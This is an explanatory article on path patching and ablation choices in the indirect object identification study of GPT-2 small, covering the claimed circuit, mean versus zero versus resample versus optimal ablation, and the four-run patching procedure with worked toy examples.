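# Path patching and the methods of the indirect object identification (IOI) study

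## The indirect object task and the parts of GPT-2 small under study

Path patching is a method for working out which parts of a neural network affect which others. A researcher replaces one part's output with the output it gives on a different input, and lets the replacement travel only along chosen routes through the network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model, picks the right name to finish a sentence. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The paper calls this behaviour indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of "gave".

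The five authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California. They released the paper in November 2022 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in May 2023. Researchers in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network into steps that a person can follow. Most earlier work in the field had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described larger models in broad terms.

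### The task

Every IOI prompt mentions two people and then has one of them act towards the other. IO, for indirect object, is the name that occurs once, and S, for subject, is the name that occurs twice. In the example, Mary is IO and John is S. Positions in the sentence also have labels, because much of the analysis concerns what happens at a particular word. S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, and END is the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

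Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The example's thirteen words and one comma make 14 tokens. IO is at position 2, S1 at 4, S2 at 10 and END, the final "to", at 14.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, one of which reads "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They drew the names at random from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each of these words is one token long, so prompts from the same template line up position by position, which lets the researchers average over them later.

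Each template also comes in two name orders. If A is the indirect object and B is the subject, the names in the sentence about Mary and John follow the order ABBA, counting the answer. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", they follow the order BABA. Mixing the two orders rules out the simplest shortcut, always repeating the first name, because it would give the right answer on every ABBA prompt and the wrong one on every BABA prompt.

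The dataset is narrower than the term "indirect object" suggests. Most templates are variations on one scene, and in two of the 15 nobody gives anything. In those two, the pair have a long argument, and afterwards one of them "said to" the other. In every prompt, one name occurs twice and the other name is the answer. A three-step rule therefore solves the task: list the names so far, strike out any that occurs more than once, and output the one that remains. According to the paper, GPT-2 small implements roughly this rule.

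### Inside the model

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, a width of 768, and 124 million parameters (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026).

The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. This is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier parts have added, so researchers can talk about the contribution of a single part.

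Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at some destination position *i*, it takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*. The softmax function turns these scores into weights A*ij* that sum to 1, and these weights are the attention pattern. A head "attends to" a word when the weight on that word is large. The head then forms the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at *i*:

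output at *i* = W_O · Σ*j* A*ij* · (value at *j*)

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this computation are separable. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what arrives. For example, a head that copies "Mary" to END gets its query from END and its key and value from the position of "Mary". An earlier part of the model can influence the head through any of these three inputs, and path patching tests each one separately.

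Each head is labeled by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the last head in the model is 11.11.

After the attention heads, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer that transforms the residual stream at each position separately. Before every attention layer, every MLP and the output, the model applies layer norm, which shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and size. Layer norm complicates analysis because its scaling depends on the whole vector, so contributions that add up exactly in the residual stream add up only approximately after layer norm.

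Finally, the model multiplies the stream at END by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Scoring a completion

The study's main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name (IO) minus the logit of the repeated name (S). Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56. IO scored above S 99.3% of the time, and the mean probability of IO was 49%.

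Softmax exponentiates logits, so a logit difference of 3.56 makes the correct name e^3.56, or about 35, times as likely as the incorrect one. On a prompt where "Mary" had a probability of 49%, "John" would have about 1.4%, and all other tokens together would have about half.

The 99.3% accuracy is based on comparing only the two names. A prompt counts as a success if the model ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it ranks "the" above both. Accuracy is lower under a stricter rule that requires the correct name to rank first in the whole vocabulary. This may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI at roughly 80% (79.7% in its own run).

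*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons, both applicable here, for measuring the logit difference rather than the probability. First, some parts of the model raise the logits of both names because the sentence calls for a name, and subtraction cancels their effect. Second, the logit difference is close to a linear function of the residual stream. A head that always lowers the duplicated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the rest of the model does, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference rises equally whether the right name's logit goes up or the wrong name's goes down, so it is useful to check the two logits individually.

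### The claimed circuit

One run of the model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are parts such as heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher claims is responsible for some behaviour. The nodes in the IOI circuit are attention heads at particular token positions. Some earlier work used finer nodes called features, which are interpretable directions in the model's internal space. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that name three unrelated people (the ABC distribution).

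They never intervene on the MLPs, layer norms or embeddings in this test, so "the circuit" always means the chosen heads plus all of those components. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other single MLP does little, but removing all eleven after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so "John" has a higher logit than "Mary" on average. They left the role of the MLPs to future work.

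In the circuit, early heads detect at S2, the second "John", that this name has occurred before. Three duplicate token heads do this by attending directly to S1. Four induction heads do it indirectly, using information about each word that two previous token heads have copied to the next word. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) then carry the information from S2 to END, where it changes the queries of three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) so that they attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" into the output. Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) lower the score of the correct name. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which take over the copying when the researchers disable the regular name movers.

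That makes 26 heads in seven classes. The workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* and the abstract on its ICLR conference page both give 28, but the full text gives 26 and lists each head by number, so 26 is the figure to use. The paper also describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model, which is true of (head, token position) pairs. The circuit uses each of its heads at one position, so in a 16-token prompt it uses 26 of the 144 × 16 = 2,304 pairs. It includes 18% of the model's heads (26 of 144).

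### Why attention patterns are not enough

Attention patterns suggested many of these labels, but a head at END that attends to "Mary" isn't necessarily responsible for the model predicting "Mary". Researchers already disagreed about this kind of inference. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that very different attention patterns could produce equivalent predictions. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by the term, and introduced a simple diagnostic test on which the alternative patterns did badly.

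The IOI circuit gives a simpler reason for caution, which is that attention weights alone do not show whether a head helps or hurts. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the names in much the same way as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. This is possible because the attention pattern is computed from queries and keys, whereas the sign of a head's output depends on its values and output matrix.

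### Activation patching

Activation patching tests how a head affects the output by changing the head's output and measuring the result. It uses two prompts and three runs of the model (*PatchLens*, 2026). Suppose the first prompt is the one about Mary and John, and the second is identical except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, which are the outputs of its internal parts. The third run uses the first prompt again, but replaces the output of one head, such as head 9.9 at END, with its saved value from the second prompt. Everything after head 9.9 then responds as it normally would. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" drops, head 9.9's output carried information that differs between the two prompts and that the answer depends on.

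The result reflects only the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and call for a name, so the comparison does not detect parts of the model that handle those facts, because they behave alike in the two runs. The score can also mislead. If the normal logit difference is about 3.5 and the second prompt would turn it into −3.5, a patch that only breaks the model, leaving both names equally likely, moves the score to 0 and so appears to have half of the full effect.

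The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In the standard example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin (the mediator) affects the disease too. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1.

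Vig and colleagues then split this total effect in two. The natural indirect effect of a part, measured by activation patching, is the change in the ratio when the prompt still says "nurse" but the part takes the value it would have had with "man". The natural direct effect is the change when the prompt says "man" but the part keeps its "nurse" value, which measures how much of the change bypasses the part. A model can be run on the same sentence any number of times, whereas a clinical trial can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug. In GPT-2 small, on one set of test sentences, they needed to intervene on only 10 heads to match the effect of intervening on all 144, an early sign that a behaviour might depend on a small part of the network. Their interventions changed a head's attention weights, whereas Wang and colleagues replace its whole output.

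The direction of a patch affects which heads look important. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, from denoising, which puts normal activations into a corrupted run. If a behaviour needs two heads at once, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either head is enough on its own, noising one has no visible effect because the other still works, so only denoising reveals their role. The IOI study's path patching experiments use noising, with IOI prompts as the normal run, so a head with a working substitute can look unimportant.

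Ordinary activation patching also doesn't show how the heads in a circuit are connected. Everything downstream responds to the change, so a drop in the logit difference could mean that a head affected the output directly or through a later head. Path patching separates these two effects.

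## Choosing what to put in place of a removed activation

A head always outputs some vector, so a researcher who wants to run the model without that head has to replace its output with another vector. Activation patching uses the head's output on a second prompt. A knockout is meant to turn off one part of the model and leave the rest of the computation alone. No replacement does this perfectly, and the choice of replacement affects which heads seem to matter.

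### Zeros and noise

The simplest knockout is zero ablation, which sets the head's output to a vector of zeros. Because the model adds each head's output to the residual stream, this amounts to deleting the head. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and suspected this was because zero is an arbitrary value.

Suppose one coordinate of a head's output lies between 9 and 11 on every prompt. During training, the later parts of the model adapt to a fixed offset of about 10 from this head in the residual stream. Zero ablation shifts the stream by about 10, even though the head's output never varied by more than 1 from that value. Most of the resulting damage comes from removing the offset rather than from losing the head's information about the prompt.

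Zero ablation is still common, partly because it needs no reference data and works on any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it in its main experiments but repeats them with mean ablation, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

Another option is to add random Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words, and let the model compute its activations from the scrambled input. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study how GPT models recall facts. The noise does not fully remove the original word, because the noisy vectors are still centred on its embedding. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that both noise and zeros can push activations well outside the range the model normally produces.

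### What an average keeps

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a single reference input. If *a*(*x*) is the head's output on prompt *x*, and *x′* stands for a reference input, the replacements are:

- zero ablation: 0
- mean ablation: the average of *a*(*x′*) over all reference inputs
- resample ablation: *a*(*x′*) for one reference input

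Both a mean and a resample keep anything that is the same on every reference input, so the choice of reference inputs determines what the knockout removes. In the example above, both keep the offset of about 10. A mean averages out most of what varies between inputs, whereas a resample replaces it with the details of one other input.

Replacing an activation with a mean can also insert information, if the mean is taken over prompts from a different condition. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts containing either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. They zeroed selected heads to see how much of this change disappeared. Separately, they replaced the heads' outputs with their means from the opposite condition, to see whether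 the preference shifted to what it would have been in that condition. They required both tests because a drop after zeroing might only show that the model was disrupted. When the two letters alternated, three heads were enough to do well on both tests. Zeroing them removed 92% of the effect, and patching in the opposite means scored 0.91 out of 1 for reproducing it.

### Why Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC sentences

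Wang and colleagues rejected the obvious reference set, IOI prompts, because every IOI prompt repeats a name. The mean activation over these prompts would therefore keep the information that a name is repeated, which is a large part of what the model needs to solve the task.

The IOI study used the ABC distribution for replacement activations. ABC prompts come from the same templates and random procedure as IOI prompts, but with three unrelated names in place of IO and the two mentions of S. For example, an ABC prompt might read "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The grammar is the same as in an IOI prompt, but no name occurs twice and nothing singles out one person as the recipient.

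To see the difference, take a hypothetical head whose output at S2 is the sum of three vectors:

- **n**, which means "a name is here"
- **d**, which identifies the name and is measured relative to the average name, so that it averages to zero over all names
- **r**, which means "this name is repeated" and is present only when that is true

On the prompt about Mary and John, the head outputs **n** + **d**(John) + **r**. The four possible knockouts have different effects:

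| Replacement | New output | "A name is here" | Which name | "This name is repeated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | lost | lost | lost |
| IOI mean | **n** + **r** | kept | lost | kept |
| ABC mean | **n** | kept | lost | lost |
| ABC resample | **n** + **d**(Naomi) | kept | replaced with a wrong name | lost |

If this head's role is to signal duplicates, an IOI mean leaves the signal in place, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the head doesn't matter. Zero ablation removes the signal but also removes **n**, so any drop in performance could come from either removal. The ABC mean removes the two pieces of information that distinguish the answer and keeps the one that every sentence of this kind shares.

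Real heads may be more complicated. ABC prompts also share constant features, such as a third name that is new. If the head outputs a separate vector for "this name is new", the ABC mean includes that vector. The knockout then passes a false signal to the rest of the model, because the third name in an IOI prompt is a repeat.

An average over a small sample also retains some information about the particular names in it. According to Miller and colleagues, the original means used about seven ABC prompts per template. If the **d** vectors of different names are unrelated, the average of seven of them is about 38% (1/√7) as long as a typical one. With 100 prompts, it would be about 10% as long.

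The IOI study uses the ABC mean for its knockouts and a resample for its path patching experiments. The resampled activation comes from a copy of the same sentence with three random names. The copy keeps the original place and object, whereas the mean averages over many prompts with various places and objects.

### One mean for each template and position

Each node in the IOI circuit is a head at one token position, so each needs its own mean. The token at a given position can have different grammatical roles in different templates. For example, token 11 is the second mention of the subject in "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". It is the verb "gave" in "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", and the comma in a template that begins "When [B] and [A] got a [OBJECT] at the [PLACE],".

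Wang and colleagues averaged activations only over prompts from the same template. These prompts line up token by token, so each position has the same role in every prompt. An average across templates could mix activations from a name, a verb and a comma at the same position. Such an average would match none of them and would remove the information that the token is a name, which the researchers wanted to keep.

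Using ABC prompts matters more when the mean is taken within a template. In a single template with a fixed name order, S1 is always at the same position, so a mean over IOI prompts would still encode that a name is repeated and where it first occurred.

### The replacement partly defines the task

A mean keeps whatever the reference inputs share, so a circuit tested with means doesn't have to compute any of it. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a tool called Tracr compiled a short program directly into its weights without training. The model, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs at each position the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

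X-Proportion has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. One connection, or edge, runs from the input straight to that head. The model uses this edge only for the position of each letter, presumably to restrict the count to the letters so far.

Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on the knockout:

- Under zero ablation, the head loses the positions and the model fails, so the edge is necessary.
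- Under resample ablation, the replacement comes from another string, such as z, w, w, y, x. The letters differ, but the third letter is still in third place. The head receives the same positions as before, so the edge is unnecessary.

The disagreement had already distorted a comparison of methods. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion and a second compiled model to test three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. They treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct circuits, but all three algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered those circuits. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and scored all three against the edges needed under resampling, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

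Both versions of the circuit are valid, because the edge belongs in the circuit only if working out positions is part of the task rather than given. Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to IOI. They recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. They recommend mean ablation to those who want to know how the model picks the right name once it is going to output one, which is what the IOI circuit explains.

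Zero ablation alone would not be enough to study a mechanism that raises the logits of both names equally, because equal increases cancel in the logit difference. The study would also need a different measure, such as the probability of the correct name.

### Objections to the mean

In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, a stricter test based on resampling. They objected that mean ablation can put the model in states it never normally reaches, change measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may depend on.

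A small example shows the first and third problems. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half of the reference prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later MLP responds only to the absolute value of this output. The mean is 0, which the head never outputs. Replacing the output with the mean stops the MLP from responding, although it originally responded equally strongly on every prompt. A resample would supply either +1 or −1 and leave the MLP's response unchanged.

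In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend replacing a removed activation with its mean. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each part had few connections. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task while every other part was fixed at its mean activation.

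They argue that these problems will rarely make a bad circuit look good. An unnatural value in a part outside the circuit matters only if the circuit depends on that part. Even then, it should lower performance much more often than it raises it, so they expect the unpredictable effects to add noise and worsen the circuit's score on average. To partly address the problem of lost variation, they also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, and performance collapsed.

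They also concede that replacing an activation with its mean is a weaker test than resampling it. If a part is irrelevant, any value it takes on ordinary text should be an acceptable replacement. In their early experiments, this standard was much harder to meet.

The defence of mean ablation applies only when a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit, because accidental damage then counts against the circuit. When a researcher instead knocks out a single head to see whether it matters, a large drop in performance is taken as evidence that the head matters, so accidental damage makes it look more important than it is.

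### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) estimates how large this accidental damage is. It distinguishes two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that the part carried about the prompt, and only this effect shows how important the part is. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives it a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

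Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the part's output with the constant that does the least damage:

*a** = the value of *a* that minimises the average of L(M(*x*, *a*), M(*x*)) over task prompts *x*

Here M(*x*) is the full model's prediction, M(*x*, *a*) is its prediction with the part fixed at *a*, and the loss L measures how far apart the two are. There is no formula for *a**, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

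No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. This is true by definition for zero and the mean, which are both constants. A random resample uses a different value each time, so its expected damage is an average over those values, none of which can do less damage than the best constant. Since all of these replacements delete everything specific to the prompt, any damage beyond what the best constant does must be due to spoofing.

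On IOI in GPT-2 small, most of the damage from ablation came from the replacement itself. For the median head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under a resample from another IOI prompt, and 32% of that under an ABC mean. By this measure, the replacement accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent importance of a typical head or layer under an ABC mean.

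Path patching uses a paired ABC resample, which changes the names in the sentence and keeps everything else. This replacement did better, with the optimal loss at 89% of the loss it produced, partly because the paired sentence keeps information about the original prompt, such as the place and object, and so deletes less. Li and Janson also ranked the model's parts by importance under each method. The ranking from paired resampling had a correlation of 0.91 with the optimal ranking, 0.83 with the ranking from the ABC mean and 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation, which supports the decision to reject zero ablation.

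Even with optimal ablation, the ABC distribution is still needed. Li and Janson choose the constant that works best on IOI prompts, all of which repeat a name. In the example of the three vectors, the constant can include **r**, as the IOI mean does. Optimal ablation measures how much a part's variation between IOI prompts matters, so it can miss a signal that is present on all of them.

### How broad the reference set should be

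Gao and colleagues averaged over general Python code from the model's training data, a much broader set than ABC prompts, because narrow comparisons can miss parts of a circuit. In one of their tasks, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to predict whether ".add" or "+=" comes after its name. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the variable's initial value, so patching from one to the other leaves the variable's name intact. A circuit tested this way could omit the parts that copy the name to where the model needs it. A mean over general code removes the name, so the circuit has to include those parts. In early experiments, patching between paired prompts made good scores easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

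A broad average can also be too far from the task to be useful. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. A prompt might show several complaints labelled "bar" and several compliments labelled "foo", followed by a new sentence to label. They identified heads in Qwen3-4B that seemed responsible for this ability. At the last position, they then kept only these heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head.

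They scored each run by how far the log-probability of the correct label exceeded that of the wrong one, which they call the margin. With rare words as labels, the margins were:

| Heads kept at the last position | Others replaced with a mean over natural text | Others resampled from a matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| The identified heads | −0.79 | 0.67 |
| A random set of similar size | −0.83 | 0.16 |
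| None | −0.82 | 0.19 |

With the natural-text mean, the identified heads did no better than random heads or no heads. The test would have failed any small set of heads, so this result does not refute the circuit. It replaced about a thousand outputs at once with values that were 2.5 times as far from the heads' real outputs as a mean over the study's own prompts. Together, these replacements pushed the residual stream outside the range of anything the late layers had received before.

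With matched prompts, the identified heads were clearly ahead. The two columns don't test exactly the same set, because by then the researchers had added 12 heads to the original 67. A matched mean gave a similar result, though, with a margin only 0.26 below the intact model's. The broad mean may have worked at OpenAI because Gao and colleagues searched for circuits that performed well under it, whereas Gao and Gao first found their heads through other experiments.

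Matching prompts proved easy to get wrong. Gao and Gao's dataset listed each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and their first resampling test took its replacement from the next prompt. When the labels were invented words, the next prompt had the same sentences sorted into the same two groups, so the replacement leaked information that helped the model. When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", the next prompt could have the two labels swapped, so the replacement pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Correcting the mistake for the invented labels moved the 79-head circuit from 0.49 above the intact model to 0.28 below it.

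Even with correct matching, resampling lowered the margin by 0.5 to 0.9 more than the mean did when the labels were meaningful words. About half the time, the matched prompt has the opposite answer, and any head outside the circuit that carries evidence about the answer then supports the wrong label. A mean blends the evidence for both labels and favours neither. An ABC resample largely avoids this problem because its three names are unrelated to the original two. Putting "Naomi" where "John" was, for example, removes evidence about the answer without directly supporting "Mary" or "John".

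## Running path patching from a sender to a receiver

In path patching, the researcher replaces the output of one part of the model, the sender, and only one later part, the receiver, gets the replacement. In the IOI study, the sender is always an attention head. The original prompt is an IOI sentence, and the new prompt is its paired ABC prompt, which has three random names.

Every later part of the model reads from the residual stream, so changing a head's output changes the input of everything downstream. Wang and colleagues avoid this by first computing the input the receiver would get if the head's output were changed, then running the model normally with only that input changed.

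### The four runs

Suppose the sender is head 7.9 and the receiver is the query of head 9.9 at END. For each pair of prompts, the procedure runs the model four times:

1. Run the new prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original prompt again with head 7.9's output from the new prompt. Freeze every other head, which means forcing it to give the same output as in run 2. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute. At head 9.9, calculate the query from the altered residual stream and save it, then overwrite the head's output with its frozen value.
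4. Run the original prompt a last time, with the saved query in head 9.9 and no other change. Head 7.9 gives its normal output, and everything after head 9.9 responds as it normally would.

The effect of the path is the logit difference in run 4 minus the logit difference in run 2. A negative number means that the path normally helps the model prefer "Mary" to "John". Wang and colleagues average this over more than 200 pairs of prompts. In pseudocode:

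```
new  = run(x_new)                  # run 1
orig = run(x_orig)                 # run 2

run x_orig with:                   # run 3
    output of sender h    = new[h]
    output of other heads = orig
    MLPs, layer norms     = recomputed
    save input of receiver r as patched[r]

final = run x_orig with:           # run 4
    input of receiver r   = patched[r]
    everything else       = recomputed

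effect = logit_diff(final) - logit_diff(orig)
```

Freezing matters because the layer 8 heads are between heads 7.9 and 9.9. If they were not frozen, they would pass the change on to head 9.9, and its query would reflect those indirect routes too. Freezing a head in an unedited run does nothing, because its output would be the same anyway.

The procedure is shorter when the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the receiver Wang and colleagues use to measure a head's effect on the output. Run 3 already produces the altered stream, so the researcher only has to apply the final layer norm and the unembedding matrix to it.

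### A toy network with four routes

A small example shows what path patching counts. Suppose a network has three heads and no MLPs or layer norms:

- Sender *h* gives 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the new one.
- Head *p* outputs half of *h*, so it gives 1 on the original prompt.
- Receiver *r* outputs *h* + *p*, so it gives 3.
- The final score is *h* + *p* + *r* = 2 + 1 + 3 = 6.

Activation patching sets *h* to 0 and recomputes everything that depends on it. Both *p* and *r* fall to 0, so the score falls by 6, which is the total effect of *h*.

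For path patching from *h* to *r*, run 3 sets *h* to 0 but freezes *p* at 1, so *r* would output 0 + 1 = 1. In run 4, *h* and *p* are back at 2 and 1, and only *r* has changed. The score is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, a drop of 2. For path patching from *h* to the output, the output receives 0 from *h* while *p* and *r* stay at 1 and 3. The score is again 4, a drop of 2.

The other 2 points of the total effect go through *p*. Half of this travels from *p* straight to the output, and half goes through *r* first:

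| Route | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| *h* → output | 2 |
| *h* → *r* → output | 2 |
| *h* → *p* → output | 1 |
| *h* → *p* → *r* → output | 1 |
| Total | 6 |

In causal mediation terms, *h* has a direct effect of 2 on the score and an indirect effect of 4. Whether an effect is direct depends on the receiver. Path patching from *h* to *r* measures the direct effect of *h* on *r* by the change in the final score, which *r* may influence through any number of later heads.

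A single experiment with *p* as the receiver gives a drop of 2 and doesn't separate the last two routes, because everything after *p* responds in run 4. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) notes that path patching usually changes a set of paths that share some connections, rather than one complete path from input to output. In the toy network, the researcher can separate the two routes by making *p* the sender and patching it to the output and to *r* in turn. This works because *p* depends only on *h*. In a real model, the new value of *p* would also reflect everything else that differs between the prompts.

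Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under activation patching. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, part A may affect the output only through part B, or A may affect the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens its signal. Replacing A's output changes B and the final score in both cases, but path patching from A to the output changes the score only in the second.

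Using several receivers at once needs more care because their separate effects may not add up. With either *p* or *r* as the only receiver, the drop is 2, but with both as receivers it is 3 rather than 4. Run 3 saves an input for *r* computed with *p* frozen, and run 4 forces *r* to use that input even though *p* has changed, so *h* can't affect *r* through *p*.

The same thing can happen when the receivers are the queries of all three name movers, two of which are in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Wang and colleagues switched to ordinary activation patching to study which signals the S-inhibition heads carry, explaining that later name movers depend on earlier ones and that path patching leaves out such interactions between heads of the same class.

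### When the effects stop adding up

The four routes add up to exactly 6 because the toy network only adds and multiplies by constants. Now suppose *r* responds only to the part of its input above 2, so that *r* = max(0, *h* + *p* − 2). On the original prompt, *r* is 1 and the score is 4. Setting *h* to 0 along the route to *r* leaves an input of 1, and setting *p* to 0 along its route to *r* leaves an input of 2. Either change reduces *r* to 0, so each route receives credit for all of *r*'s output.

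The opposite happens if *r* is capped at 1, so that *r* = min(1, *h* + *p*). Either input alone is then enough to keep *r* at 1, so path patching measures no effect through either route.

| Drop in score | *r* = *h* + *p* | *r* needs both inputs | *r* needs either input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* → output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *h* → *r* → output | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *h* → *p* → output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *h* → *p* → *r* → output | 1 | 1 | 0 |
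| Sum of the routes | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Activation patching of *h* | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Attention produces both kinds of error in real models. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that if all other scores stay fixed, the weight on one word is a sigmoid function of its score. Suppose a name mover puts a weight of 0.99 on "Mary", and two earlier heads each contribute 2 to the score for that word. Removing one contribution lowers the weight to 0.93, and removing both lowers it to 0.64. The two separate drops add up to 0.12, about a third of the joint drop of 0.35. A researcher who tests one sender at a time could conclude that neither matters much, so it is worth also patching the strongest senders together. Wang and colleagues did this with the four S-inhibition heads to see how the name movers' attention changed.

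Layer norm is also nonlinear and affects even the direct route to the output. If a replacement shrinks the residual stream from length 10 to length 8, layer norm scales it back up, and every other head's contribution grows by 25%. Part of the measured effect then comes from heads that the researcher did not patch. One remedy is to freeze the scaling factor at its original value, which makes contributions add up exactly but removes an effect that the real model has.

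*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interaction" for the part of an effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. It proves that interactions are zero if everything downstream is affine (linear plus a constant) between the original and replacement values. The maximum size of an interaction grows with the distance between those values.

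Compiled models are a poor test of whether effects add up, because they store each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the contributions mostly do add. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied 129 small transformers compiled with Tracr and found essentially no interaction anywhere in 99 of them.

### Choosing the receiver

When the receiver is a head, the researcher has to choose whether to patch its query, key or value. Queries and keys both affect the head's attention, but changing the query at END affects only attention from END, while changing the key at a word affects attention to that word from every later position.

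Wang and colleagues sometimes reasoned about which of these inputs to test instead of testing all of them. For the name movers, they tested only the queries. These heads seemed to copy whatever word they attended to, which left little to explain through the values. The researchers also expected the key at "Mary" to contain little about the task, because the model can use only earlier words at each position and the second "John" comes later. For the S-inhibition heads, they tested all three inputs and found the strongest effects through the values and no significant effects through the queries.

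Queries and keys both act through the attention pattern, so a researcher who doesn't need to separate them can intervene on the pattern. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that freezing the pattern separates every route through it from the routes through the values. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) uses this idea in two tests, both of which make a change early in the model. The first copies only the resulting attention patterns of selected heads into an otherwise unchanged run. The second keeps the early change but freezes those patterns. For the heads most involved in the model's decision, the patterns carried a substantial part of the effect.

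The researcher also has to choose which positions to patch. The IOI study patches senders at END when the receivers are the name movers' queries, and at S2 when the receivers are the S-inhibition heads' values. For the induction heads, the receiver is the key at the word after S1 ("went" in the example). Patching every position at once takes fewer runs and doesn't require guessing where the information is. However, it can't show whether a head matters because of what it does at S2 or at END, and it adds together effects that may have opposite signs.

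### What counts as a direct route

In the IOI study, a direct route from one head to another can pass through any number of MLPs, because run 3 recomputes them, but not through any other head. *How To Do Patching Fast* attributes this choice to the researchers' view that the task mostly involves moving information between words, which only heads can do.

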